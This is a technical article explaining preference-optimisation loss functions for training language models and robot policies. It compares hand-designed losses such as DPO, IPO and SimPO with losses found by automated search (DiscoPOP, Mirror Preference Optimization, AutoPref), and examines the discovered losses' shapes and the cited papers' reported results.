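# Testing automatically discovered loss functions for learning from preferences against hand-designed ones

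## Learning from preference pairs and the standard loss functions

Preference optimisation trains a model on comparisons instead of on correct answers. A human or automatic judge marks the better of two outputs that began from the same starting point, and training adjusts the model to favour that output. The approach came partly from robotics and games, and developers of chat assistants now use it widely because people often find it easier to choose the better of two answers than to write an ideal one.

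A loss function is a formula that assigns each comparison a number, and training adjusts the model to make that number small. Researchers have written most of these formulas by hand. Since 2024, a few groups have used automatic search to choose the formula, and they report that the results beat the hand-designed losses. Judging those reports requires some familiarity with the standard losses, which are more alike than their different names would lead a reader to expect.

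### Pairs, policies and the Bradley-Terry model

A preference pair consists of a starting point $x$, a chosen output $y_w$ and a rejected output $y_l$ (for "win" and "lose"). For a language model, $x$ is a prompt and $y$ an answer. For a simulated robot, $x$ is an initial position and $y$ a trajectory, the sequence of states and actions that follows. The model being trained is called the policy, written $\pi_\theta$, and $\pi_\theta(y|x)$ is the probability it gives to output $y$ given $x$. The policy generates an answer token by token and a trajectory action by action, so the log probability of an output is the sum of the log probabilities of its tokens or actions.

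Preference training usually follows supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the policy learns to imitate good examples. A frozen copy of the fine-tuned policy serves as the reference policy, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, for measuring how far the policy drifts during preference training.

Most of the theory rests on a model of choice that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. It assumes that every output has a hidden reward $r$, and that only the gap between two rewards matters:

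$$P(y_w \text{ chosen}) = \frac{e^{r(y_w)}}{e^{r(y_w)}+e^{r(y_l)}} = \sigma\big(r(y_w)-r(y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(u)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-u}}$$

If two outputs have rewards of 3 and 1, then $e^3 \approx 20.1$ and $e^1 \approx 2.7$, and the first output wins with probability 20.1/22.8, or 88%. Only the difference between the rewards matters, so rewards of 103 and 101 also give 88%. A difference of 1 gives 73%, and a difference of 0 gives 50%. The model puts all outputs on one scale, so it cannot represent a judge who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A.

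### Reinforcement learning from human feedback

The older method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), uses the Bradley-Terry model in two steps. The first step fits a reward model, a network that takes a prompt and an answer and returns a number. Training minimises $-\log\sigma(r(y_w)-r(y_l))$ over the collected pairs. The loss is 0.13 for a pair that the network ranks correctly with a gap of 2, and 2.13 if it ranks the pair the wrong way round with the same gap.

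In the second step the policy produces outputs, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning raises the average score minus a penalty for drift:

$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi,\pi_{\text{ref}}), \qquad \mathrm{KL}(\pi,\pi_{\text{ref}})=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)}\right]$$

The KL divergence is zero when the two policies are identical and grows as they become more different. The penalty matters because the reward model is accurate only on outputs similar to those it was trained on, and a policy trained without the penalty will learn to produce answers that score well because of the reward model's errors.

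Zhao, Joshi and colleagues (2023) point out in *SLiC-HF* that the usual RLHF algorithm keeps separate reward and value networks in memory alongside the policy and has to generate new outputs throughout training. Offline preference optimisation avoids both by training directly on a fixed set of pairs. However, Alfano, Sapora and colleagues (2024), in *Meta-Learning Objectives for Preference Optimization*, still call RLHF the superior approach overall, though more resource-intensive.

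### How DPO removes the reward model

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed that the policy can do the reward model's job. Their loss, DPO, comes out of the RLHF objective in a few lines of algebra. First divide the objective by β and gather everything under one logarithm:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\log\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}{\pi(y|x)}\right]$$

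The numerator is not yet a probability distribution, because it does not sum to one. Let $Z(x)$ be its sum over all possible outputs, and define

$$\pi^*(y|x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

The objective then equals $-\mathrm{KL}(\pi,\pi^*)+\log Z(x)$. Only the first term depends on the policy, and it is largest when $\pi=\pi^*$. So the best policy is $\pi^*$, which is the reference policy reweighted towards high reward. *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* (Azar, Rowland and colleagues, 2024) gives the full proof.

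Nobody can compute $Z(x)$ for a language model, since it runs over every possible answer. But taking logarithms and rearranging gives the reward in terms of the policy:

$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)}+\beta\log Z(x)$$

The Bradley-Terry model needs only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt. The $Z(x)$ terms are identical, and they cancel:

$$r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)=\beta\rho, \qquad \rho=\log\frac{\pi^*(y_w|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w|x)}-\log\frac{\pi^*(y_l|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l|x)}$$

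Put the trainable policy $\pi_\theta$ in place of $\pi^*$, so that the probability of the observed choice is $\sigma(\beta\rho)$, and maximise the likelihood of the data. That is the DPO loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}=-\log\sigma(\beta\rho)=\log\big(1+e^{-\beta\rho}\big)$$

The log-ratio difference, ρ, measures how much more the policy favours the chosen output over the rejected one than the reference policy does. The two policies are equal when training begins, so ρ starts at 0 for every pair. Suppose training raises the log probability of the chosen output from −42 to −40 and lowers that of the rejected output from −44 to −45. Then ρ = 2 − (−1) = 3. But ρ is also 3 if the chosen output falls from −42 to −43 while the rejected one falls from −44 to −48. DPO gives both cases the same loss, although in the second case probability has moved to outputs outside the pair. Alfano and colleagues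 list this shift of probability towards unseen outputs as a known problem of DPO.

The constant β determines how far the policy must drift from the reference to express a given preference. To reproduce an 88% preference, βρ must equal 2, so ρ must be 20 if β is 0.1 but only 2 if β is 1. A larger β therefore keeps the policy closer to the reference.

The slope of the loss determines how strongly each pair affects the policy update. For DPO, this effect is proportional to $\beta\,\sigma(-\beta\rho)$, which is large when the policy ranks the pair wrongly and shrinks as the ranking improves. Rafailov and colleagues report that a naive version without this weighting could make the language model degenerate.

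### One scalar function, many losses

The logarithm of a sigmoid entered the derivation only through the Bradley-Terry likelihood. Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Generalized Preference Optimization*, observed that predicting which output won is an ordinary two-way classification problem, for which statisticians have been designing losses for decades. Any such loss $f$ can go where DPO has its logistic curve:

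$$\mathcal{L}=\mathbb{E}\big[f(\beta\rho)\big]$$

They require $f$ to have a negative slope at zero, so that the first steps of training raise ρ. Three of the entries below were already in use under other names when they wrote. The other three came from the classification literature and had no counterpart in preference optimisation. The numbers are the value of $f$ and its slope with respect to βρ, at the start of training (βρ = 0) and at βρ = 2, where the Bradley-Terry model gives the preferred response an 88% probability of beating the other.

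| Loss | $f(u)$, with $u=\beta\rho$ | Value at 0 | Slope at 0 | Value at 2 | Slope at 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO (logistic) | $\log(1+e^{-u})$ | 0.693 | −0.500 | 0.127 | −0.119 |
| IPO (squared) | $(u-1)^2$ | 1 | −2 | 1 | +2 |
| SLiC (hinge) | $\max(0,1-u)$ | 1 | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| Exponential | $e^{-u}$ | 1 | −1 | 0.135 | −0.135 |
| Truncated quadratic | $\max(0,1-u)^2$ | 1 | −2 | 0 | 0 |
| Savage | $1/(1+e^{u})^2$ | 0.250 | −0.250 | 0.014 | −0.025 |

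Comparing the values across rows means little, since multiplying a loss by a constant doesn't move its minimum. The methods differ in the sign of the slope at βρ = 2. DPO's slope is still negative there, so training keeps widening the gap, though with less and less force. SLiC's slope is zero once βρ passes 1, so it has stopped widening the gap. IPO's slope is positive because βρ is above its target of 1, so training pulls ρ back down.

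Azar and colleagues designed IPO for cases in which DPO does harm by widening the reward gap without limit. If one output wins every recorded comparison, the Bradley-Terry model can fit the data only with an infinite reward gap, and the best policy then gives the loser zero probability whatever the value of β. Small datasets can easily produce such data. When raters prefer an answer 80% of the time, three raters will all choose it in about half of cases (0.8³ = 0.51), and the data will look unanimous. With two possible outputs, a uniform reference policy and a unanimous preference, DPO ends up giving the winner a probability of 100%, while IPO gives it 62% if its constant is 1 and 99% if its constant is 0.1. Tang and colleagues add that real preferences are almost never deterministic, and that losses with tails like DPO's behave reasonably well in practice. DPO users also tend to stop training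 early.

IPO and SLiC each appear in two forms, which causes trouble when people compare these losses. Azar and colleagues write IPO as $(\rho-\frac{1}{2\tau})^2$, which matches the squared loss above, up to a constant factor, only if β = 2τ. Setting τ = 0.1 therefore puts the minimum at ρ = 5, while setting β = 0.1 puts it at ρ = 10. The two forms of SLiC differ more. The original loss of Zhao and colleagues has no reference policy and includes an SFT term, while Tang and colleagues kept its hinge, applied it to βρ and left out the SFT term. Both are called SLiC, and "SLiC-HF" below means the original.

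Even with consistent notation, losses with the same β can constrain the policy by different amounts. Near ρ = 0, any smooth $f$ behaves like a squared loss, with a first-order term that rewards raising ρ and a second-order term that penalises ρ². Tang and colleagues measure the strength of the penalty by β times the ratio |f″(0)/f′(0)|. That ratio is 1 for IPO and 0.5 for DPO, so DPO needs about twice the β to constrain the policy equally early in training. Farther from ρ = 0, the tails of the loss matter more, and the difference can be larger.

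The penalty also differs from the KL term in RLHF because it averages ρ² over the outputs in the dataset, whereas the KL term averages over outputs that the policy produces. In a summarisation experiment, Tang and colleagues found that the two quantities moved together while the policy stayed near the reference, but no longer did so when β was small and the policy moved away from the reference.

### Losses that do not fit the form

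Several well-known losses are not functions of βρ alone, because they omit the reference policy, include an SFT term, or correct for length. In the table, $a_w$ and $a_l$ are the policy's log probabilities of the chosen and rejected outputs, $b_w$ and $b_l$ are those of the reference policy, and $n_w$ and $n_l$ are the outputs' lengths in tokens. All the losses are minimised. Most of the formulas follow the comparison list in *SimPO* (Meng, Xia and Chen, 2024).

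| Loss | Formula | SFT term | Reference policy | Length normalisation | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SLiC-HF | $\max(0,\delta-a_w+a_l)-\lambda a_s$ | yes | no | no | δ |
| RRHF | $\max(0,-\frac{a_w}{n_w}+\frac{a_l}{n_l})-\lambda a_w$ | yes | no | yes | no |
| CPO | $-\log\sigma(\beta a_w-\beta a_l)-\lambda a_w$ | yes | no | no | no |
| ORPO | $-\log p_w-\lambda\log\sigma\big(\log\frac{p_w}{1-p_w}-\log\frac{p_l}{1-p_l}\big)$ | yes | no | yes | no |
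| SimPO | $-\log\sigma(\frac{\beta}{n_w}a_w-\frac{\beta}{n_l}a_l-\gamma)$ | no | no | yes | γ |
| R-DPO | $-\log\sigma(\beta\rho+\alpha n_w-\alpha n_l)$ | no | yes | no | varies with length |
| KTO | $-\lambda_w\sigma(\beta(a_w-b_w)-z)-\lambda_l\sigma(z-\beta(a_l-b_l))$ | no | yes | no | no |

In SLiC-HF, $a_s$ is the log probability of a target output that the policy learns to imitate. The target comes from the SFT data or is the best-ranked of the model's own samples. Zhao and colleagues included the term to keep the policy near its starting point without keeping a second copy of the weights in memory. CPO and RRHF use the chosen output as the target.

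ORPO merges SFT and preference training into a single phase. Its second term compares odds, computed from $p=e^{a/n}$, the average probability per token. Alfano and colleagues write the loss with the probability of the whole output instead. For an answer of several hundred tokens, that probability is so close to zero that it practically equals the odds, so their second term reduces to CPO's with β = 1.

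SimPO addresses a mismatch between how DPO trains a model and how the model generates text. DPO trains the ratio of the model's probabilities to those of a reference policy, but generation uses only the model's own probabilities. Meng and colleagues found that after DPO training, the chosen answer had the higher average log probability in only about half of the training pairs. SimPO therefore trains that average directly, with a target margin γ between the chosen and rejected answers. They report that without dividing by length, the model drifted towards longer and worse answers. Because β in SimPO multiplies a per-token average, the values they recommend (2.0 to 2.5) cannot be carried over to DPO.

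R-DPO handles length differently, by penalising the policy by α for each token. Subtracting αn from the reward in the RLHF objective and repeating the DPO derivation puts the length difference inside the sigmoid, with the sign shown. When the chosen answer is longer, its length then accounts for part of the preference, and the policy learns less from that pair. One survey, *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024), prints the opposite sign, which would favour longer answers if α were positive.

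Unlike the other losses here, KTO needs no pairs. Each output is labelled good or bad on its own, and the loss compares the output's log ratio with a running baseline $z$, which is β times the average drift from the reference policy. The SimPO list has a plus sign before KTO's second term, but minimising that version would make bad outputs more probable. The minus sign used here follows from the general form in *Relative Preference Optimization* (2024), which is a weight times one minus the output's utility.

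### Why search for a loss automatically

Six choices of $f$, combined with four optional parts (an SFT term, a reference policy, length normalisation and a margin), give 96 candidate losses, not counting different values of their constants, though not all of them would be sensible. Researchers also keep designing more by hand. *Cal-DPO* (2024) adds a calibration term to existing losses, *RePO* (2025) builds on the same hinge shape as SLiC, and *AMaPO* (2025) adapts the margin.

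Theory gives only limited help in choosing among these losses. DPO was attractive because minimizing its loss gives the best policy under the RLHF objective. Tang and colleagues proved the same for every loss in their family, each with respect to the reward model that its own $f$ would have fitted, so this property is no reason to prefer one of them over another. The Bradley-Terry assumption does imply the logistic loss, but that matters only to those who accept the assumption, and Azar and colleagues developed IPO because they did not want to rely on it.

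There is reason to doubt that a search over $f$ will find much. Tang and colleagues trained summarisation models with all six functions over a range of β and scored them with an 11-billion-parameter preference model. The best results were similar for all six, at similar distances from the starting policy, but the β that produced them was about 1 for the two quadratic losses and nearer 10 for most of the others. A search that holds β fixed could therefore easily favour a function because it suits that β. The study covered only one task and six textbook functions chosen in advance, so unfamiliar shapes, or losses fitted to noisy or uneven data, might still perform differently.

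Lu, Chan and colleagues (2024), in *Discovering Preference Optimization Algorithms with and for Large Language Models*, are optimistic about finding better losses. They say it is an open question which loss performs best across tasks, and argue that human creativity has limited the candidates tried so far. In their search, a language model writes new versions of $f$ as code. Alfano and colleagues evolve a parametrised family that also varies how the loss measures distance from the reference policy. Both kinds of search need only a number that measures how well the trained policy performs. For a simulated robot, the true reward is known, so the simulator supplies this number. For a language model, the number usually comes from another model acting as judge, so scoring each candidate takes more resources and the score is less certain.

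## How a search produces a new loss function

A search for a loss function runs one training procedure inside another. The inner loop takes a candidate loss, trains a policy with it from start to finish and measures the result. The outer loop uses that measurement, the selection score, to choose the next candidate. If $\pi_f$ is the policy that comes out of training with the loss $f$, and $\eta$ is the selection score, the outer loop is looking for

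$$\max_f \; \mathbb{E}\big[\eta(\pi_f)\big]$$

The expectation is needed because two trainings with the same loss don't give exactly the same policy. The outer loop can treat the inner loop as a black box, but it needs a complete training for every candidate. The compute required for one training therefore limits how many losses it can try. The DiscoPOP search trained a large language model about 100 times. The search over Mirror Preference Optimization (MPO) trained a small robot controller 65,536 times for each loss it found.

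The method is older than offline preference optimisation. Lu and colleagues trace it to earlier searches for reinforcement-learning rules. Some of these searches evolved formulas from a hand-made set of operations, and others trained a neural network to serve as the loss. Lu and colleagues instead had a language model write the candidates as Python code, so that nobody has to define the space of formulas beforehand.

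### The DiscoPOP search

GPT-4 wrote the candidate loss functions. Sakana AI, the company that ran the project with the universities of Oxford and Cambridge, also tried Gemini 1.5 and Llama 3 and reports that all three models could write usable losses.

The opening prompt casts GPT-4 as a machine learning researcher, asks it to draw on the literature on binary classification, and fixes β at 0.05. It then lists four known losses as code, each with its score: DPO (7.8875), the hinge from SLiC (7.88125), IPO (7.84) and a pairwise version of KTO (7.603). GPT-4 replies with a short rationale, a name and a function. The function receives the log probabilities of the chosen and rejected outputs under the policy and the reference policy, and must return one number per pair. Each round then has four steps:

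1. A unit test runs the function on sample inputs. If it fails, the error message goes back to GPT-4, which tries again.
2. The inner loop trains a 7-billion-parameter model, a version of Google's Gemma that has already had supervised fine-tuning, for two epochs on the preference dataset Argilla DPO Mix 7K. The learning rate, batch size and other settings are the same for every candidate and come from a published recipe for DPO.
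3. The trained model answers MT-Bench, a set of 80 questions with a follow-up to each, and GPT-4 marks the answers out of 10.
4. The average mark goes back into the conversation with a request for the next loss.

The DPO and hinge scores in the opening prompt differ by 0.00625, which is how much the average changes if one of the 160 answers scores one point higher.

Lu and colleagues print one run in full. Of its 18 proposals, four failed the unit test, and one of the 14 trained beat DPO. GPT-4 first added a margin to DPO, which scored 7.71. It then mixed DPO with the hinge loss (7.74, and 7.86 after reweighting), borrowed the focal loss from object detection (7.84) and tried label smoothing, which did far worse than anything else (6.43).

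GPT-4's explanations weren't always right. It described the score of 7.74 as slightly better than the DPO baseline. It said a later candidate gave more weight to recent decisions, but the code weighted pairs by their position in the batch, which is unrelated to their age. That candidate scored 7.87, and GPT-4 took this as a reason to try another weighting, which halves the loss on pairs with ρ below zero. The new loss scored 7.94 and was the run's only success. A search like this can benefit from a mistaken argument because it evaluates the code only by its score.

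The scores seem to help GPT-4, at least on an easier problem. Lu and colleagues ran the same procedure with and without reporting the scores in a side experiment on CIFAR-10, a standard image-classification dataset. Without the scores, GPT-4's proposals were worse and it improved on its earlier ideas less often. Changing the sampling temperature or the order of past results made little difference. They didn't repeat these checks on the preference search, where each candidate takes far more compute to test.

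Each training run took about 30 minutes on eight A100 GPUs, or 4 GPU-hours. Training about 100 candidates therefore took some 400 GPU-hours, or a little over two days if they ran one after another, plus the time to generate and score MT-Bench answers. This is little compute for a language-model experiment, but each candidate was trained only once, at a single value of β.

The search produced a shortlist of seven losses that scored above DPO on MT-Bench, and Lu and colleagues then trained models with all seven on further tasks. DiscoPOP had ranked sixth of the seven on MT-Bench, with a score of 7.916, but they singled it out because it did consistently well on the further tasks and had an unusual shape. They therefore made the final choice themselves, partly using results from the same tasks that serve as DiscoPOP's held-out tests.

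### The shape of DiscoPOP

DiscoPOP blends DPO's logistic loss with the exponential loss, in proportions that change with ρ:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DiscoPOP}}=\big(1-\sigma(\beta\rho/\tau)\big)\log\big(1+e^{-\beta\rho}\big)+\sigma(\beta\rho/\tau)\,e^{-\beta\rho}, \qquad \tau=0.05$$

The loss is close to DPO's when ρ is well below zero, because the sigmoid is then close to 0, and close to the exponential loss when ρ is well above zero, because the sigmoid is then close to 1. GPT-4's code applied the sigmoid to ρ itself. Lu and colleagues later added the constant τ so that the loss depends on ρ only through βρ, and set it to 0.05, the value of β during the search. The two versions are identical when β = 0.05, since βρ/τ then equals ρ. Two of the three equations for the loss in their paper contain a sign error, and the form above matches the code.

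Every pair starts training at ρ = 0, where the loss is half of 0.693 plus half of 1, or 0.847. Its slope with β = τ = 0.05 is

$$\frac{d\mathcal{L}}{d\rho}\bigg|_{\rho=0}=\frac{1}{4}(1-\log 2)-\frac{1}{2}\cdot\frac{\beta}{2}-\frac{1}{2}\cdot\beta=0.0767-0.0125-0.0250=+0.0392$$

The two negative terms are the slopes of the logistic and exponential losses, each at half weight, and both push ρ up, as a preference loss should. The positive term comes from the blending: as ρ rises, weight moves from the logistic loss, which is 0.693 at this point, to the exponential loss, which is 1, so the total rises. The positive term is about twice as large as the two negative terms combined, so the first update with DiscoPOP pushes the policy towards the rejected outputs. DPO's slope at the same point is negative, at −0.025.

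| ρ | DiscoPOP value | DiscoPOP slope | DPO value | DPO slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −20 | 1.313 | −0.037 | 1.313 | −0.037 |
| −2.37 | 0.786 | 0 | 0.754 | −0.026 |
| 0 | 0.847 | +0.039 | 0.693 | −0.025 |
| 1.44 | 0.878 | 0 | 0.658 | −0.024 |
| 5 | 0.777 | −0.037 | 0.576 | −0.022 |
| 20 | 0.368 | −0.018 | 0.313 | −0.013 |

DiscoPOP's formula gives a positive slope at zero, so it falls outside the family of losses defined by Tang and colleagues, who required a negative slope there. Lu and colleagues list "negative gradients" at the starting point among DiscoPOP's surprising features. This conflicts with their formula, and a negative slope would not be surprising because DPO has one too.

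Lu and colleagues also mislabel an axis, giving the positions of the loss's two turning points as values of βρ when they are values of ρ. They place the local minimum at −2.3714, where the loss is 0.785929, and the local maximum at 1.44012, where it is 0.87829. Substituting these positions for ρ in the formula gives 0.7859 and 0.8783, which match the reported losses, whereas substituting them for βρ gives 2.46 and 0.24. In terms of βρ, the turning points lie at −0.119 and 0.072, very close to the start.

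If each pair had its own parameters, gradient descent would move its ρ from 0 to −2.37 and stop there, with the policy favouring the rejected output about eleven times more than the reference policy does. In practice most pairs escape, presumably because all pairs share the same weights, so an update for one pair can push another past the loss's local maximum at ρ = 1.44. Beyond that point the loss slopes downward, and at ρ = 5 it is 1.7 times as steep as DPO's. The early push towards the rejected output may still have a lasting effect. On evaluation pairs, the DiscoPOP model ranked the two outputs correctly less often than models trained with DPO, the hinge loss or one of the other discovered losses, even though its MT-Bench score was higher than the DPO model's.

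Lu and colleagues suggest that the dip is useful because it catches pairs with unreliable labels. They tested this on film reviews, using a classifier that scores how positive each review is. About 1.35% of the training pairs lay between the turning points, and the scores of the two reviews in those pairs differed by 0.98 on average, compared with 3.90 for all other pairs. If they sorted the pairs by βρ, as their label indicates, the band they examined was twenty times as wide as the dip, and less than 1.35% of the pairs fell in the dip itself.

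Their table also gives a mean difference of 4.09 for the pairs below the minimum and 1.14 for those above the maximum, but the overall mean of 3.86 is possible only if these two numbers are swapped. After this correction, the pairs to the left of the dip are closely matched, as are those inside it. Any loss would probably produce this pattern, because pairs that differ little are hard to rank.

The dip does explain one failure at small β. Because the turning points are fixed in βρ, a smaller β spreads them out in ρ. At β = 0.01 the dip runs from ρ = −11.9 to 7.2, so a pair must move much farther to escape it. Lu and colleagues found that a model trained on film reviews with this β got stuck writing mostly negative reviews when the goal was positive ones, which they attribute to the local minimum. With β at 2.5 or 5, training collapsed after a sudden spike in the loss. The search used only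 β = 0.05, so it did not select against losses that fail at other values.

### Mirror Preference Optimization

Alfano and colleagues first replaced the KL penalty in the objective behind DPO with a general Bregman divergence. Repeating the derivation with this change gives a family of losses to search.

A Bregman divergence starts from a strictly convex function $h$. To compare two distributions $p$ and $q$, draw the tangent to $h$ at $q$ and measure how far $h$ lies above it at $p$:

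$$D_h(p,q)=h(p)-h(q)-\langle\nabla h(q),\,p-q\rangle$$

If $h(p)=\sum p\log p$, this is the KL divergence. If $h(p)=\sum p^2$, it is the squared Euclidean distance. In this setting $h$ has the name mirror map. Searching over functions of a whole distribution would be unwieldy, so Alfano and colleagues use only mirror maps that a single increasing function φ generates, through its inverse:

$$h_\phi(\pi)=\sum_a\int_1^{\pi(a)}\phi^{-1}(u)\,du$$

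They also need φ to be a 0-potential, their term for a function that, roughly, takes every positive value and falls towards zero without reaching it. The best policy then never gives any output zero probability.

Their main result, Theorem 3.1, covers the policy $\pi^*$ that maximises reward minus β times this divergence. If the reference policy gives every action a positive probability, then

$$r(y)=\beta\,\phi^{-1}\big(\pi^*(y)\big)-\beta\,\phi^{-1}\big(\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\big)+c(x)$$

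By the theorem, an output's reward is β times the difference between $\phi^{-1}$ of its probability under the best policy and $\phi^{-1}$ of its probability under the reference policy, plus a constant that depends only on the starting point $x$. The proof sets the derivative of the objective with respect to $\pi(y)$ to zero, which gives $r(y)-\beta\phi^{-1}(\pi(y))+\beta\phi^{-1}(\pi_{\text{ref}}(y))-\lambda=0$. The multiplier λ makes the probabilities sum to one, so it is the same for every output and becomes the constant $c(x)$. If $\phi^{-1}$ is the logarithm, the theorem gives the reward expression from DPO's derivation.

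The choice of scale can greatly affect the measured size of a change in probability. A rise from 0.90 to 0.99 is an increase of 0.10 on the logarithmic scale but 2.40 on the log-odds scale that ORPO uses.

The constant cancels for two outputs with the same starting point, as before. This leads to two families of training objectives, both of which the policy maximises. The two-step family assumes that supervised fine-tuning has already produced a reference policy:

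$$g\Big(\beta\big[\phi^{-1}(\pi(y_w))-\phi^{-1}(\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w))-\phi^{-1}(\pi(y_l))+\phi^{-1}(\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l))\big]\Big)$$

The function $g$ is increasing and plays the part of $-f$ in the earlier notation. With $g=\log\sigma$ and $\phi^{-1}=\log$, this is DPO. The one-step family assumes a uniform reference policy, whose terms cancel, and adds a generalised SFT term with a third increasing function ψ:

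$$\psi\big(\pi(y_w)\big)+\lambda\,g\Big(\phi^{-1}(\pi(y_w))-\phi^{-1}(\pi(y_l))\Big)$$

Setting ψ to the logarithm, $\phi^{-1}$ to the log-odds and $g$ to $\log\sigma$ gives the version of ORPO that uses the probability of the whole output.

To search the families, Alfano and colleagues represent each of $g$, $\phi^{-1}$ and $\psi$ by a neural network with one hidden layer of 126 units. The units are split equally among nine increasing functions, such as the cube, the square root, the exponential and the hyperbolic tangent. All weights must be non-negative. A sum of increasing functions with non-negative weights is also increasing, so every allowed setting of the weights gives a valid member of the family. Each output also includes an extra logarithm or log-odds term so that the search can still find DPO and ORPO.

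The outer loop is an evolution strategy. Let ζ stand for all the weights of the loss. Backpropagation could in principle compute how the final reward depends on ζ, but it would have to pass through every update of the inner loop, which for 12 epochs on 1,280 pairs in batches of two means 7,680 updates. Memory usually forces people to cut such a calculation short, and the resulting gradient is biased. The evolution strategy estimates the gradient from final results alone:

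1. Draw 128 random directions ε. For each one, form two losses with weights $\zeta+s\varepsilon$ and $\zeta-s\varepsilon$, where the step $s$ starts at 0.03.
2. Train one agent with each of the 256 losses.
3. Run each agent for 100 trajectories in the simulator and average the true reward, which gives $\hat F$.
4. Estimate the gradient as the average of $\frac{\varepsilon}{2s}\big(\hat F(\zeta+s\varepsilon)-\hat F(\zeta-s\varepsilon)\big)$ and update ζ with it.

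If the first agent of a pair earns 3,600 and the second earns 3,400, that pair pushes the update along ε, or in the opposite direction if the results are reversed. The update averages over 128 such comparisons, so no single one has to be reliable.

In the main task, a simulated ant has to learn to walk without using one of its legs. The search for a loss for this task ran for 256 generations, which took 256 × 256 = 65,536 trainings and about 6.6 million test trajectories. Alfano and colleagues report nine discovered losses for different kinds of data, which would take roughly 590,000 trainings if all nine searches had the same length. This many trainings is feasible only because the policies are small and the simulator is fast. With the 7-billion-parameter model from the DiscoPOP search, 65,536 trainings would take about 262,000 GPU-hours, or 30 years on one GPU.

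When $g$ was fixed at $\log\sigma$, the two-step search arrived at DPO again, and the one-step search found a variant of CPO with different constants. The search could replace the KL divergence but found nothing better. Alfano and colleagues conclude that the improvements came from changing $g$, so the choice of divergence, the new part of their theory, contributed little. The function $g$ corresponds to the one that GPT-4 rewrote in the DiscoPOP search.

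The losses with a learned $g$ look quite different from the hand-designed ones. Write Δ for the policy's log probability of the chosen output minus that of the rejected one. In simplified form, and as quantities to maximise, the loss found on data of mixed quality and the loss found on data with 30% of labels flipped are

$$0.82\log\pi(y_w)+1.7\Delta+0.33\Delta^2+0.36\Delta^3 \qquad\text{and}\qquad 0.82\log\pi(y_w)+\max\big(1.39\Delta^2,\;0.12\Delta\big)$$

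The squared term in the second formula must be treated as zero when Δ is negative. Otherwise, training would push incorrectly ranked pairs further in the wrong direction, which cannot happen if $g$ is increasing. Alfano and colleagues also describe the preference term as inactive for those pairs.

The slope of the preference term grows as the ranking of a pair improves in these two losses, whereas it shrinks in DPO and CPO. In the first loss, it is 1.7 at Δ = 0 and 7.3 at Δ = 2. In the second, it is 5.6 at Δ = 2 and zero at Δ = −2, where only the SFT term still acts. Giving less weight to badly ranked pairs is a sensible response to flipped labels, because a pair that contradicts a partly trained policy has a fair chance of being mislabelled. It also means that the losses are fitted to the flipped labels in the search data.

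### How the two searches differ

| | DiscoPOP search | MPO search |
|---|---|---|
| What can vary | Any Python function of four log probabilities | Up to three increasing functions |
| Source of new candidates | GPT-4, given earlier code and scores | Random changes to network weights |
| Policy in the inner loop | 7-billion-parameter language model | Controller of a simulated robot |
| Selection score | GPT-4's marks on MT-Bench | True reward, averaged over 100 trajectories |
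| Trainings | About 100 in all | 65,536 per loss on the ant task |
| Hardware | 8 A100 GPUs | 4 L40S GPUs |

DiscoPOP searches a larger space than MPO but guarantees no properties of the losses it finds. GPT-4 could have written a loss with the wrong slope at zero, and the unit test checked only that the code ran and returned output of the right shape. The MPO networks could not have produced the DiscoPOP loss, because its dip makes it non-monotone. This is a drawback of MPO only if the dip helps, and the evidence that it does is weak.

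The selection scores also differ in quality. The MPO search used the true reward, whereas in the DiscoPOP search GPT-4 both proposed the candidate losses and supplied the scores. However, the DiscoPOP search tested losses on language models, the kind of model they were meant for. Alfano and colleagues searched on one task and hoped the results would transfer to another, but the losses with a learned $g$ did poorly on language models.

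People made many of the decisions in both searches. Lu and colleagues chose the four example losses, the value of β, the training recipe and the winner. Alfano and colleagues chose the family, the nine building blocks, the task and the kinds of bad data. The training recipe is easy to overlook, but like a fixed β, it favours losses that suit it. In the DiscoPOP search, the recipe came from work on DPO.

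### Later searches

A more recent search combines code written by a language model with an exact score that takes little compute. Gu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AutoPref*, looked for preference losses for combinatorial optimisation, where a neural network builds a delivery route or a factory schedule step by step. The network generates many solutions to the same problem, and every two solutions of different quality form a preference pair. The labels contain no errors, since the quality of a solution can be computed exactly. Unlike in offline preference optimisation, the pairs change during training as the policy improves.

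Their objective has two parts, each a program written by the language model. A pair loss $\ell_i$ determines what the policy learns from pair $i$, and a weight $\omega_i$ determines how much that pair counts among all the pairs from the same problem:

$$\frac{\sum_i \omega_i\,\ell_i}{\sum_i \omega_i+\epsilon}$$

Gu and colleagues search for the pair loss first, with all weights equal, then freeze it and search for the weights. Searching for both at once would make it hard to tell which part made a candidate bad. They admit that their approach can miss a pair loss and weights that work only together.

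Before any training, each candidate must pass four groups of checks. It must run quickly and return finite gradients. Swapping the better and worse solutions must reverse the signs of the gradients. Rescaling all costs, or adding a constant to them, must leave the loss practically unchanged. The weights must also vary, or the second stage would only repeat the first. The DiscoPOP search lacked the second check, and DiscoPOP would fail it at ρ = 2. Its slope is −0.015 there and +0.008 at ρ = −2, so the gradient on each output keeps its sign when the labels are swapped.

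Each candidate that passes is trained briefly twice, once from a random start and once from a partly trained policy. Its score is its average improvement over a hand-designed loss trained from the same starting points with the same data and budget. The second starting point guards against losses that help only early in training, and the shared baseline removes differences in difficulty between the two starting points. Gu and colleagues also discard candidates that closely resemble one another, since language models tend to produce small variations on whatever last scored well.

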